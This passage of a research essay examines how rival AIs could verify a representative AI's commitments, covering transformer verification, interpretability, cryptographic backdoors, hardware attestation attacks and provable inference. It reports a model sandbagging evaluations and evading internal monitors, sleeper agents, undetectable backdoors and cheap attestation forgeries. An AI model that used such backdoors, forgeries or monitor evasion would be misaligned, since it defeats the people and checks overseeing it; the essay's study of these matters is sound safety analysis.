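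For large language models, researchers mostly settle for other kinds of guarantee. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), a paper on verifying transformers (the type of network behind current language models), lists filters around a model, statistical guarantees over a range of prompts, and monitors that enforce explicit rules on an agent's actions. None of these covers the network's own worst-case behavior, which is what a rival has to worry about.

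Proofs exist about small parts of language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani verified the circuit that decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark, over all 128 possible inputs. He then did the same for 1,280 prompts in a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. This required removing one type of component from the model and replacing some of its attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use, with short programs. The guarantee therefore covers only the rebuilt model. The approach failed on the nearly identical task of closing a square or curly bracket, where the extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads.

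*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at a similar scale and extends findings about a single input to a small neighbourhood around it. A deal between superintelligences would fall outside all such neighbourhoods of the inputs the parties had tested.

### Using explanations to shorten proofs

A verifier that knows how a network works can skip checking many cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a one-layer network with 8,320 weights that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 versions, and all used the same method. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in its value, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the network copies whatever it attends to.

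The researchers then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Each gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The table shows four of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the network's overall structure | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
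| The same, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The network's real accuracy is 99.92% throughout. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. This takes about four million times less computation than checking every sequence. The proofs that use less computation replace parts of the network with a simplified description and assume that whatever the description leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible.

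*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the verifier as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A bad explanation makes the bound weak but never false, so the representative could give rivals the explanation itself, just as it could send them a proof along with its program.

The bound is an average over all inputs. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, so a guarantee of 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers without identifying them. A rival that cares about one negotiation learns little from this. Trying every input would identify the errors, but a language model that reads just ten word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs.

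The bounds also get worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows why in its attempt to automate these proofs. A crosscoder redescribes the activity of many layers of a network as a single list of features, ideally ones that people can understand. Let ε*ₗ* be the largest possible gap between the real activity at layer *l* and the crosscoder's description of it. Then

ε*ₗ* = *Kₗ* ε*ₗ*₋₁ + δ*ₗ*,

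where *Kₗ* is the most by which layer *l* can magnify a difference, and δ*ₗ* is the new error that arises at that layer. If every layer can double a difference, an error of 1 at the first layer could grow to 2²⁹, or over 500 million, by the thirtieth. Real errors usually stay far smaller than this, but a proof has to allow for the worst unless it can show why the worst won't happen.

According to the same paper, Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for small networks trained on an algebraic task, a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. The paper itself studies language models that write children's stories, the main one with 33 million parameters. It gives informative bounds within single layers but none for a whole model. Its most hopeful result is that crosscoders can be trained to make bounding easier. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the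 strongest feature at each unit preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

### Estimates that fall short of proof

A rival can cooperate without being certain, so a good estimate of how often the representative would cheat might be enough without a proof. Running the representative many times produces such an estimate, but *N* runs provide almost no information about behaviour with a probability far below 1/*N*.

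The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, is trying to calculate such probabilities from the weights without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) recounts that Christiano, who also worked on FairBot, and his colleagues asked in 2022 whether a general method for this exists. ARC calls the results mechanistic estimates, and formerly called them heuristic arguments. Roughly, the method tracks how a distribution of inputs changes through each layer. ARC assumes that unexplained errors are unrelated, and so mostly cancel, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. A proof would have to allow for the worst case, in which the errors combine to do the most harm.

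ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the first case in which estimating a network's behavior from its weights clearly beats running it on sampled inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the estimates sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as *N* runs of the network, they sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%. ARC hopes such estimates could eventually expose a model that behaves well on every training input but would later turn on its developers. A rival would want similar estimates if it worried that an AI representing humans might, in rare cases, betray it.

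But these networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. Training creates structure that the method can't yet handle, and ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly trained networks become hard to understand as they grow. It is a collection of very small trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a version with 10 parameters and two numbers, the researchers derived the error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights. They more or less understand a version with 32 parameters. They don't yet fully understand one with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers, although they know what some of its units do.

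ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture behind this work, roughly that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computation if given suitable advice about the network. The representative could supply this advice about itself, as it could supply an explanation for a compact proof. A misleading explanation can only weaken a proof, but advice that omits the one piece of structure that matters could presumably make an estimate falsely reassuring. The rival would then have to trust the representative again, at least until it could find that structure on its own.

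### What an interpretability report could certify

Most interpretability research provides less than a bound or an estimate. Researchers usually train a second, simpler network to stand in for part of the model and express that part's activity as a short list of active features. They label each feature by the inputs that activate it. They might then report that no feature related to deception was active while the representative considered an agreement.

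How useful this is depends on how closely the stand-in follows the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences and checked whether the strongest features stayed the same. In their leading example, the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen correctly describe pathogens, but after a small rewording they describe workplace culture. An auditor who relied on them would let the reworded request through.

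They ran the test on five families of small open models and compared the twenty strongest features before and after the sentence was reworded, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the score in the worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When another language model rephrased the sentence, it was between 0.05 and 0.38. A score of 0.05 means only about two of the twenty features were on both lists.

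Part of the instability comes from the models themselves, because a model that processes the two sentences differently should show different features. In the researchers' tests, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. Ladner and Althoff also adapted verification tools to prove a limit on how far a stand-in can depart from one layer of the model across a set of rewordings. Training with this limit in mind lowered it by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could prove that a feature would persist for only two or three of the top twenty. The tools don't yet scale to a complete model.

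Interpretability may be better at finding reasons to distrust an AI than at showing that it can be trusted. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early findings that sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a particular cue, show unusual interactions between features. A rival could use a signal like this to reject a representative, but the signal's absence would not show that the representative will keep its word, because another mechanism might produce the same betrayal.

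A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, is much easier to read than its weights, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this evidence has become less dependable. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, but concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

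OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. Monitors might flag a model less because it behaves better or because it hides more of its misbehaviour, although OpenAI has other evidence that Astra improved. A rival that read only the representative's reasoning would have trouble determining whether the representative was behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

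All of this reflects what human researchers can do with current methods. A superintelligence would presumably have much better ones, so it matters whether anything about a network's policy would stay hidden from a reader with excellent methods.

### Backdoors that no efficient reader can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret key change a network's behaviour by giving it a suitable input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their networks are classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The key holder can flip the answer for any input by changing the input slightly.

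Let *h* be a network from honest training and *h*′ one from dishonest training. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *D* that runs in polynomial time,

|Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]| is negligible.

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, and negligible means the difference shrinks faster than one over every fixed power of that size. In practice, no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing.

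The first of the paper's two main results applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who can run the network but can't see inside it can't detect the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might notice the backdoor, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. So a rival that relied on simulation alone could run the network for as long as it liked without ever seeing the backdoor at work.

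In the second result, the backdoor is hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. This result covers a much narrower class of networks, those with a single hidden layer whose random weights training does not change. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers assumes the same. For the other, which uses ReLU units, the proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. The dishonest developer uses the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

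Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model with ordinary training, let alone for a superintelligence. But if it did extend to the representative, its developers could build in deviations that no rival with limited computing power could detect. The representative could then cheat, as long as someone on its side could send it the trigger at the right moment.

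For the networks the theorem covers, even honest developers couldn't always prove in reasonable time that their network has no backdoor. If they could always produce a checkable proof from the weights and the training records, a rival could run the same procedure on any network. It would get a proof only for the clean ones, because false statements have no valid proofs, and so would have an efficient test for backdoors. The theorem rules out such a test, even if the tester also sees the random numbers used in training. The representative couldn't settle the matter by reading its own weights either, and might sincerely deny having a backdoor that its developers had planted.

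The theorem rules out every efficient test for the backdoor, including any that a superintelligence could invent. If the best attack on a key takes 2²⁵⁶ steps, a machine that performs 10³⁰ steps per second would need about 4 × 10³⁹ years to complete it.

Nobody has proved the assumptions that one-way functions exist and that the lattice problems are hard, and a superintelligence might find a fast method that human cryptographers have missed. It might also steal the key or get it from a developer. The rival may therefore be able to find the backdoor, but neither side can count on that, and a rival that found a fast method would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

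### Defences

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a defender can recover a backdoor if the attacker could influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. The network has to learn the trigger from those labels, so the attacker's training procedure is also a method for learning the trigger, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to recover.

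This helps a rival very little. The rival would need examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the representative's side wouldn't hand them over. The representative's developers also control its weights and the random numbers used in training, and Kaneko's result doesn't cover backdoors inserted through either.

A second approach is to check the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had run a prescribed procedure correctly, using random numbers that the other side supplied or that several parties generated together. This would rule out backdoors that depend on tampered randomness, but it costs much more than ordinary training and assumes everyone already agrees on the procedure. Rivals would have to take part in the representative's training or watch the humans train it again. Even then, they would know only how the policy was produced, and would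 still have to work out what it was.

A defender could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training might do this, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how to modify any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs disrupts small triggers but fails if the trigger is larger than the defender expected.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops a more reliable method, which it compares to washing one's hands without looking for germs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n*, as on a clock face, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The user repeats this with new values of *u* and takes the most common answer. The program never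 has to add *x* and *y* directly, so an error planted in that sum does no harm.

This works because addition has a known structure that lets a checker replace one question with several random ones. The paper's guarantees similarly require the correct answers to follow certain patterns, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. Decisions about whether to honour a treaty with a paperclip maximiser probably don't follow such a pattern. The defence also protects only a party that uses the cleaned version, so the representative would have to agree to let that version make the decision.

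### Handing the decision to a small program

If the representative's side is willing to take the decision away from the network, it could use a short routine of the kind described earlier, such as DupocBot, to decide whether to cooperate. The network would still negotiate, plan and look for proofs, but the rival would need proofs about only a few lines of code.

Something like this division of labour already exists. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline built around a language model in which Lean's small trusted core checks certificates. The rule-enforcing monitors that *Vertex-Softmax* lists are a looser version of the same idea. A module that acts only on valid proofs is also safe from backdoors in the network that supplies them, because no secret input can help the network produce a valid proof of a false statement.

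The rival still has to know that the module controls the network's behavior. Somani's experiments show how easily a network can bypass its readable parts. In his model with 8,000 parameters, he replaced some attention heads with short readable programs and trained the model further to restore its performance. The performance recovered, but the model had learned to do the task without the programs. When he changed the training to make the replacement heads matter, the mechanism moved to a later head. The circuit depended on the programs only after he replaced that head too and suppressed the alternative routes during training.

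For the larger model, he froze all the original weights and trained only parameters that have no effect when the program is switched off. This prevents training from creating a new bypass, though the frozen weights may already contain one, which he measures separately. In all of these experiments, bypassing the program was an easy way to do well at the task, and the model wasn't trying to cheat. A representative that could gain half a galaxy by ignoring its module would have a much stronger incentive to bypass it.

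Putting the module outside the network avoids this problem. The network's outputs would then reach the world only through the module, and a rival would have to check the wiring instead of the weights. It would still need a way to check hardware that it doesn't control. The arrangement is most convincing when cooperation requires only one act that the module alone can perform, such as releasing a cryptographic key that transfers control of a resource.

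Most agreements involve more than one act. Keeping out of a rival's territory for a million years depends on what countless ships and factories do, and networks would presumably run those. The module could be required to approve every order, but it would then have to judge whether each order broke the agreement. It could rely on the network's description of the order, but the network might falsify that. A module that could make the judgement itself would be far too complicated to read. The same problem arises if the module may retaliate when the rival cheats, because a false report from the network could make it defect.

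A small module is therefore better suited to starting an agreement than to carrying it out. It could plausibly control the handover to a jointly designed enforcer like those in the AI Futures Project's stories, because the handover happens once and the module could make it depend on a proof about the other side's module.

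## Proving that the program shown is the program running

A party that wants to cheat can publish an honest program and run a different one. Questioning its AI doesn't expose this, because a liar can give the same answers as an honest party. Even correctly stating the value of a particular weight shows only that the party has a copy of the file. The rival needs attestation, which is evidence, usually a signed hardware report, that a particular program is running on a particular machine.

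### A signed fingerprint

Suppose the representative runs in a data centre that its own side owns, and the rival has already studied its weights, its standing instructions and the software that runs them. Checking that the data centre is running this same program then takes four steps.

1. The rival computes a hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.
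2. The rival sends the machine a random number *n* that it has never used before.
3. When the machine started, its chip hashed the software it loaded, and that software hashed the weights and instructions before using them. The chip now signs all three hashes together with *n*, using a secret key fixed at manufacture.
4. The rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with its own.

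If the representative's side added "unless you can get away with it" to the instructions, the instructions' hash won't match. A report saved before the change contains the wrong *n*, and a machine without the key can't produce the signature.

A matching hash identifies the program but doesn't show what it will do. A network with a backdoor can be hashed like any other, so attestation is useful only to a rival that has studied the program and can already predict its behavior.

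The report must also come from the machine the rival is dealing with. A machine running a different program could forward the rival's number to one running the program shown, then pass back that machine's report. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection and found that none prevented this kind of relay.

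### Keeping the machine's owner out

The signature is worthless if the machine's owner can read the secret key or alter the program after the chip has hashed it. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, is meant to prevent both by encrypting the program's memory and locking out the machine's operating system and administrators. Intel and AMD build these into server processors, and Nvidia has a version for AI chips. The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used this technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

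Most customers use these environments to protect their data from a cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and little reason to tamper with its own servers. The representative's side would have a strong reason to tamper and could work on the machine undisturbed for as long as it liked.

Tampering of this kind is cheap. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device attached to a server's memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of the attack as low-cost and taking three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. An attacker could use stolen attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's equivalent system too, and run AI workloads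 without protection. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical hashes, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to the forum post, AMD took the same view and planned no firmware updates.

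A successor called DDRop followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) prices the parts at $159. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server and can do the rest in software. On Intel machines, the researchers could make a system containing any backdoor they chose pass attestation as a trusted one. The effect on AMD machines was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is possible and that both companies said the attack fell outside their threat models.

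Another attack, Fabricked, forged AMD's reports without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes it as working every time. AMD has issued firmware updates for it.

The makers' replies are defensible for ordinary cloud customers, but a rival would normally face the very case they exclude. A rival that would lose 100 by being cheated needs about 99.3% confidence that the representative is running the program it has shown. Today's chips can't provide that much confidence when the other side owns the machine and a forgery kit costs less than a cheap phone.

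### Whose chips

Even if nobody can break into a chip, the rival still has to trust whoever made it. If the representative's side makes the chips, it could keep copies of the secret keys or design a chip that signs false reports. If the rival makes them, it could add hidden functions to spy on or sabotage the representative's side.

Baker and colleagues discuss the same problem between the United States and China. They think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, partly because leading chips lack a separate security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

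Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate checking devices that read the data passing between AI chips or measure their power use. Both sides could agree on one simple, open design, perhaps developed jointly. They could then watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart.

Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If 1% of 10,000 devices are doctored, taking apart 300 devices at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one doctored device. But if only one is doctored, the chance is 3%, and one may be enough if it is attached to the machine that runs the representative.

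If the representative needs only one machine, the parties could build 100 identical ones, pick one at random for it to run on, and take the other 99 apart. A side that had doctored one machine would have a 1% chance of success, and a side that had doctored more would always leave at least one among the 99. This assumes that taking a machine apart reveals any alteration and that both sides can guard the remaining machine afterwards. The procedure would be slow and wasteful, but so is the jointly designed enforcer in the AI Futures Project's stories.

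Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it "likely futile" to design verification methods now that would withstand superintelligence, which might break current cryptography or make advanced chips outside any monitored supply chain. They also think advanced AI could strengthen some verification methods, provided that the AI doing the work doesn't sabotage it. The failures of Intel's and AMD's products show how much a design has to withstand when its owner is the attacker. But rivals and a representative would presumably design their own hardware, so they might still be able to solve the problem.

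### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output, whatever machine it ran on. The representative's side first publishes a commitment to the weights *W*, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. For each output *y* it then attaches a proof that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *F* is the procedure for running the network, *x* is the input, including the instructions, and *r* is a random seed chosen in a way that neither side can rig.

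A short proof can cover billions of multiplications because most of a network's work is adding up products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of 2ᵐ terms in *m* rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30. In each round, the prover gives a polynomial that describes the remaining sum as one variable changes. The checker picks a random point, and the next round tests the polynomial's value there. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false claim survives a round with probability at most *d* divided by the number of points the checker can choose from. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses about 2¹²⁴ such points in a proof system for language models. After the last round, the checker has to confirm only a few values using the commitment.

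Producing the proof takes the most computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, and checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. The table compares FlashProve with Sable and with VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning that Xia and colleagues cover. The ratios in the table have different baselines, so the comparison is rough.

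| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FlashProve** | Output of a model | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of normal running |
| **Sable** | Output of a model | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| **VeriLoRA** | One step of light fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step itself |

These costs are trivial for a single decision. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But proving all of the representative's computation would take dozens of times as much computing power as the computation itself.

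FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Models normally use rounded decimals, and their outputs can differ from those of the whole-number version. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's preferred words, and none matched throughout. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, claims to prove replies from models running in their normal number formats. The mismatch is inconvenient for companies that already serve the ordinary version, but it needn't matter to the representative, which could make its decisions with the whole-number version and give that version to the rival to study.

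The rival would also have to check what a proof covers. Solberg notes that FlashProve checks only one token by default, and that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply, so a treaty offer missing its final clause would still verify. Sable covers the entire reply, including the rule for when to stop. The rival also depends on the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

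A larger problem is that a proof shows what a program outputs, but not whether anyone acts on it. The representative's side could run the honest program, send the rival a valid proof that it chose "cooperate", and let a different program command its ships. The proof would bind that side only if control of something valuable depended on it. For example, a jointly designed enforcer could hold the resources and release them only on orders that come with valid proofs.

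### Running the calculation again

A check that needs less computation is to record the representative's inputs and outputs, then repeat the calculation on a machine the rival trusts. This takes about as much computation as the original run, but the outputs don't always match even when everyone is honest.

*LLM-42* (2026) traces differences between runs of the same program to rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on what else they are processing, so rounding can change a word, which can alter everything after it. *LLM-42* proposes generating text quickly, checking it with a repeatable calculation, and going back if the two disagree. *DiFR* (2025) instead repeats the calculation with the same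 random numbers and allows for small differences. It reports that this is highly effective at catching even subtle misconfigurations.

Statistical checks like this suit a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, because the substitution affects many replies. But a rival may be worried about a single reply. If it repeats a random 5% of the representative's calculations, it has a 5% chance of checking the one that matters. It would do better to repeat every important decision before it takes effect, but it would need the weights and a computer that both sides trust not to leak or falsify anything. Scher and Thiergart call shared computing infrastructure of this kind "a tall order" even for governments.

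### Proofs of training

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer prove it followed an agreed training procedure, but this is much further from practical use. At VeriLoRA's ratio, proving a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $100 billion. That ratio comes from light fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, so it is at best a rough guide to full training.

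*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of the computation by proving less. It certifies that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses, and the computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 512 tokens, counting only the operations that the system covers. The proof doesn't show how the model behaves on inputs outside the auditor's test.

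### Copies and accomplices

Attestation can show that an honest program is running, but it can't show that no dishonest program is running somewhere else. The representative's weights are a file, so its side could run a second copy with instructions to break the agreement. That side could also use a different AI or human soldiers to break it.

Work on international agreements distinguishes declared uses of computing power from undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could sign a record of every job they run, with protected system software preventing the owner from leaving jobs out. Inspectors would then check whether the declared jobs account for all the available computing time. They would also have to find any undeclared chips.

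Small gaps in these accounts could hide a lot of computation. If inspectors can account for 97% of the time on 10,000 chips, the unaccounted 3% equals 300 chips running continuously. Anthropic's benchmark ran its 400-billion-parameter model on eight chips, so 300 chips could run 37 copies of a model that size. A superintelligence might need far more hardware per copy, or far less. Baker and colleagues' proposals are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so they offer little assurance about a single hidden AI negotiator or general.

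Undeclared data centres are also hard to find. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 5,000 AI chips, which would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They recommend tracking the chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants are needed to make them. Baker and colleagues describe a stronger measure, which is to build chips that block any job that breaks the rules. If every chip had this mechanism and nobody could remove it, hidden chips couldn't run forbidden jobs. A superintelligence that could build its own chip factory would get around both measures.

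Human staff might help the rival check what the representative's side is running. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues count them among the methods closest to being ready. The people behind the representative may be unable to run many secret copies of it without some of those people revealing it. The representative can't use the same check on a rival that employs no humans, so its own side may be easier to verify in this respect.

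The software and equipment around an attested machine can also defeat the purpose of attesting it. The representative learns about the world through cables and sensors that its side controls. Its operators could feed it false reports that the rival had broken the agreement, and an honest program would then retaliate. They could also switch it off or refuse to pass on its orders.

A rival can tolerate hidden copies and unreliable operators if they cannot break the deal, for instance because only a key held inside the attested machine can unlock the resource at stake. A border agreement lacks this safeguard, because any hidden copy with a ship could cross the border.

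## Alignment or policy: what a rival needs to check

Suppose a rival could verify any fact it liked about the program that the representative is really running. It would still have to decide which fact to check. There are three candidates:

- whether the representative's goals match those of the humans it acts for, which is its alignment
- what its goals are
- what it will do in the situations that an agreement covers, or its conduct for short

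Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. A rival with proof that the representative is aligned might still not know its goals, if it had little idea what humans want. It could know an AI's goals exactly and know that no human shares them, as with a paperclip maximiser. And it could know precisely how a program behaves at a border without knowing the program's purpose, just as someone can predict when a thermostat will turn on the heat without knowing what the heat is for.

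Humans need to know whether their representative is aligned, because they give it authority to act in situations they can't foresee or even understand. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) compares alignment to a contract. In theory, perfect alignment would require a complete contract, which specifies the right behaviour in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one for an AI system, so humans depend on the AI having the right goals in situations the instructions don't cover. A rival gives the representative much less authority and may only want its border left alone.

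### The case for checking conduct alone

The programs that cooperate in program games contain no payoffs. In Critch and colleagues' Python code for DupocBot, the two actions are called C and D. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that these are only labels and could just as well be A and B. Two programs that look for proofs of A would both output A, and if A meant "defect", they would defect against each other.

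The definitions that Duclaux and colleagues use assign payoffs to the players who choose the programs. A rival therefore has to know its own payoffs, but not the representative's, to decide whether to use DupocBot. A valid proof that the representative will cooperate is just as good whether the representative cooperates out of concern for humans or because of a programming mistake.

The claim that rivals can ignore each other's goals is an inference from how the programs work. Neither paper contains it, but there are other reasons to accept it.

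A rival can't tell from an agent's goals what the agent believes. A representative that sincerely wants to keep its agreements might break one because it wrongly thinks the rival broke it first. Proving the representative's goals wouldn't rule this out, but a proof of how it will act would have to cover its response to false reports.

Goals may also be the wrong thing to verify. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that we can't objectively measure whether a system pursues goals, either by watching its behaviour or by examining its mechanism. These methods only measure how well a formal model fits the system. If so, two superintelligences could agree on every fact about the representative's program, including whether it outputs C, and still describe its goals differently.

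A rival that insists on particular goals also rules out partners that would have behaved well. Oesterheld and Filan discuss a similar issue in decision theory, where researchers compare rules for making choices. Any rule looks bad if someone punishes people for using it, so most researchers think a fair test should depend on what an agent does, not on which rule it follows. Rivals have no duty to be fair in this sense, but a rival that responds only to conduct can deal with any reliable partner, even one whose goals it dislikes.

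### What agreements leave out

The Prisoner's Dilemma has two actions, and everyone knows which one counts as cooperating. Real agreements are rarely so clear. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, which looks complete but doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

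People write incomplete contracts for many reasons. Some should trouble superintelligences less, such as the effort of drafting and the difficulty of imagining everything that could happen, though even superintelligences might fail to imagine what the others will invent. Other reasons would remain. People leave out conditions that nobody can verify, and a rival may be unable to check what happens deep inside the representative's territory. One side may avoid mentioning a possibility because doing so would reveal something private. Both sides may also leave terms open until they know more.

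*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) defines a gap more exactly. It treats a contract as a constraint on what happens while the parties carry it out. The parties comply if their policies together satisfy the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck. A contract can be incomplete because many policies comply, or because events make the constraint impossible to satisfy.

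A border agreement could have both faults. Suppose it forbids ships from crossing a line and requires each side to maintain the stations around its own stars. It doesn't mention lasers, so the representative could point a powerful one across the line and still comply. If one of the representative's stars drifts over the line, the representative can't comply, because maintaining the station there would mean sending ships across. A rival that had verified only that the representative would comply whenever possible wouldn't know what it would do in either case.

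People are more willing to sign incomplete contracts because they can count on courts, employers and conscience to fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, each rewarded for every box they carry across a room. Neither the robot's reward nor the worker's contract mentions vases, but when a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over and the worker walks around it. A representative and a paperclip maximiser share no courts or customs, and neither has much reason to feel guilty about the other's losses.

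*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) comes close to saying that AI agents need to know each other's values. It describes hypothetical agents that escalate minor trade disputes into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks, and attributes this partly to a lack of shared values and norms that would make their commitments trustworthy. Its remedies include basing commitments on values and having agents reason about which agreements each side could justify to the other. These might work between AIs that serve different groups of humans, but they are less promising with a paperclip maximiser, which shares few values with anyone.

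The parties could instead agree on a rule for gaps, such as "anything this agreement doesn't mention is forbidden". The rival could then verify that the representative follows the rule, and again wouldn't need to check its goals. But general rules of this kind work badly in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that carries boxes and is told to minimise its impact on its surroundings. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the robot should probably break a vase that is in its way.

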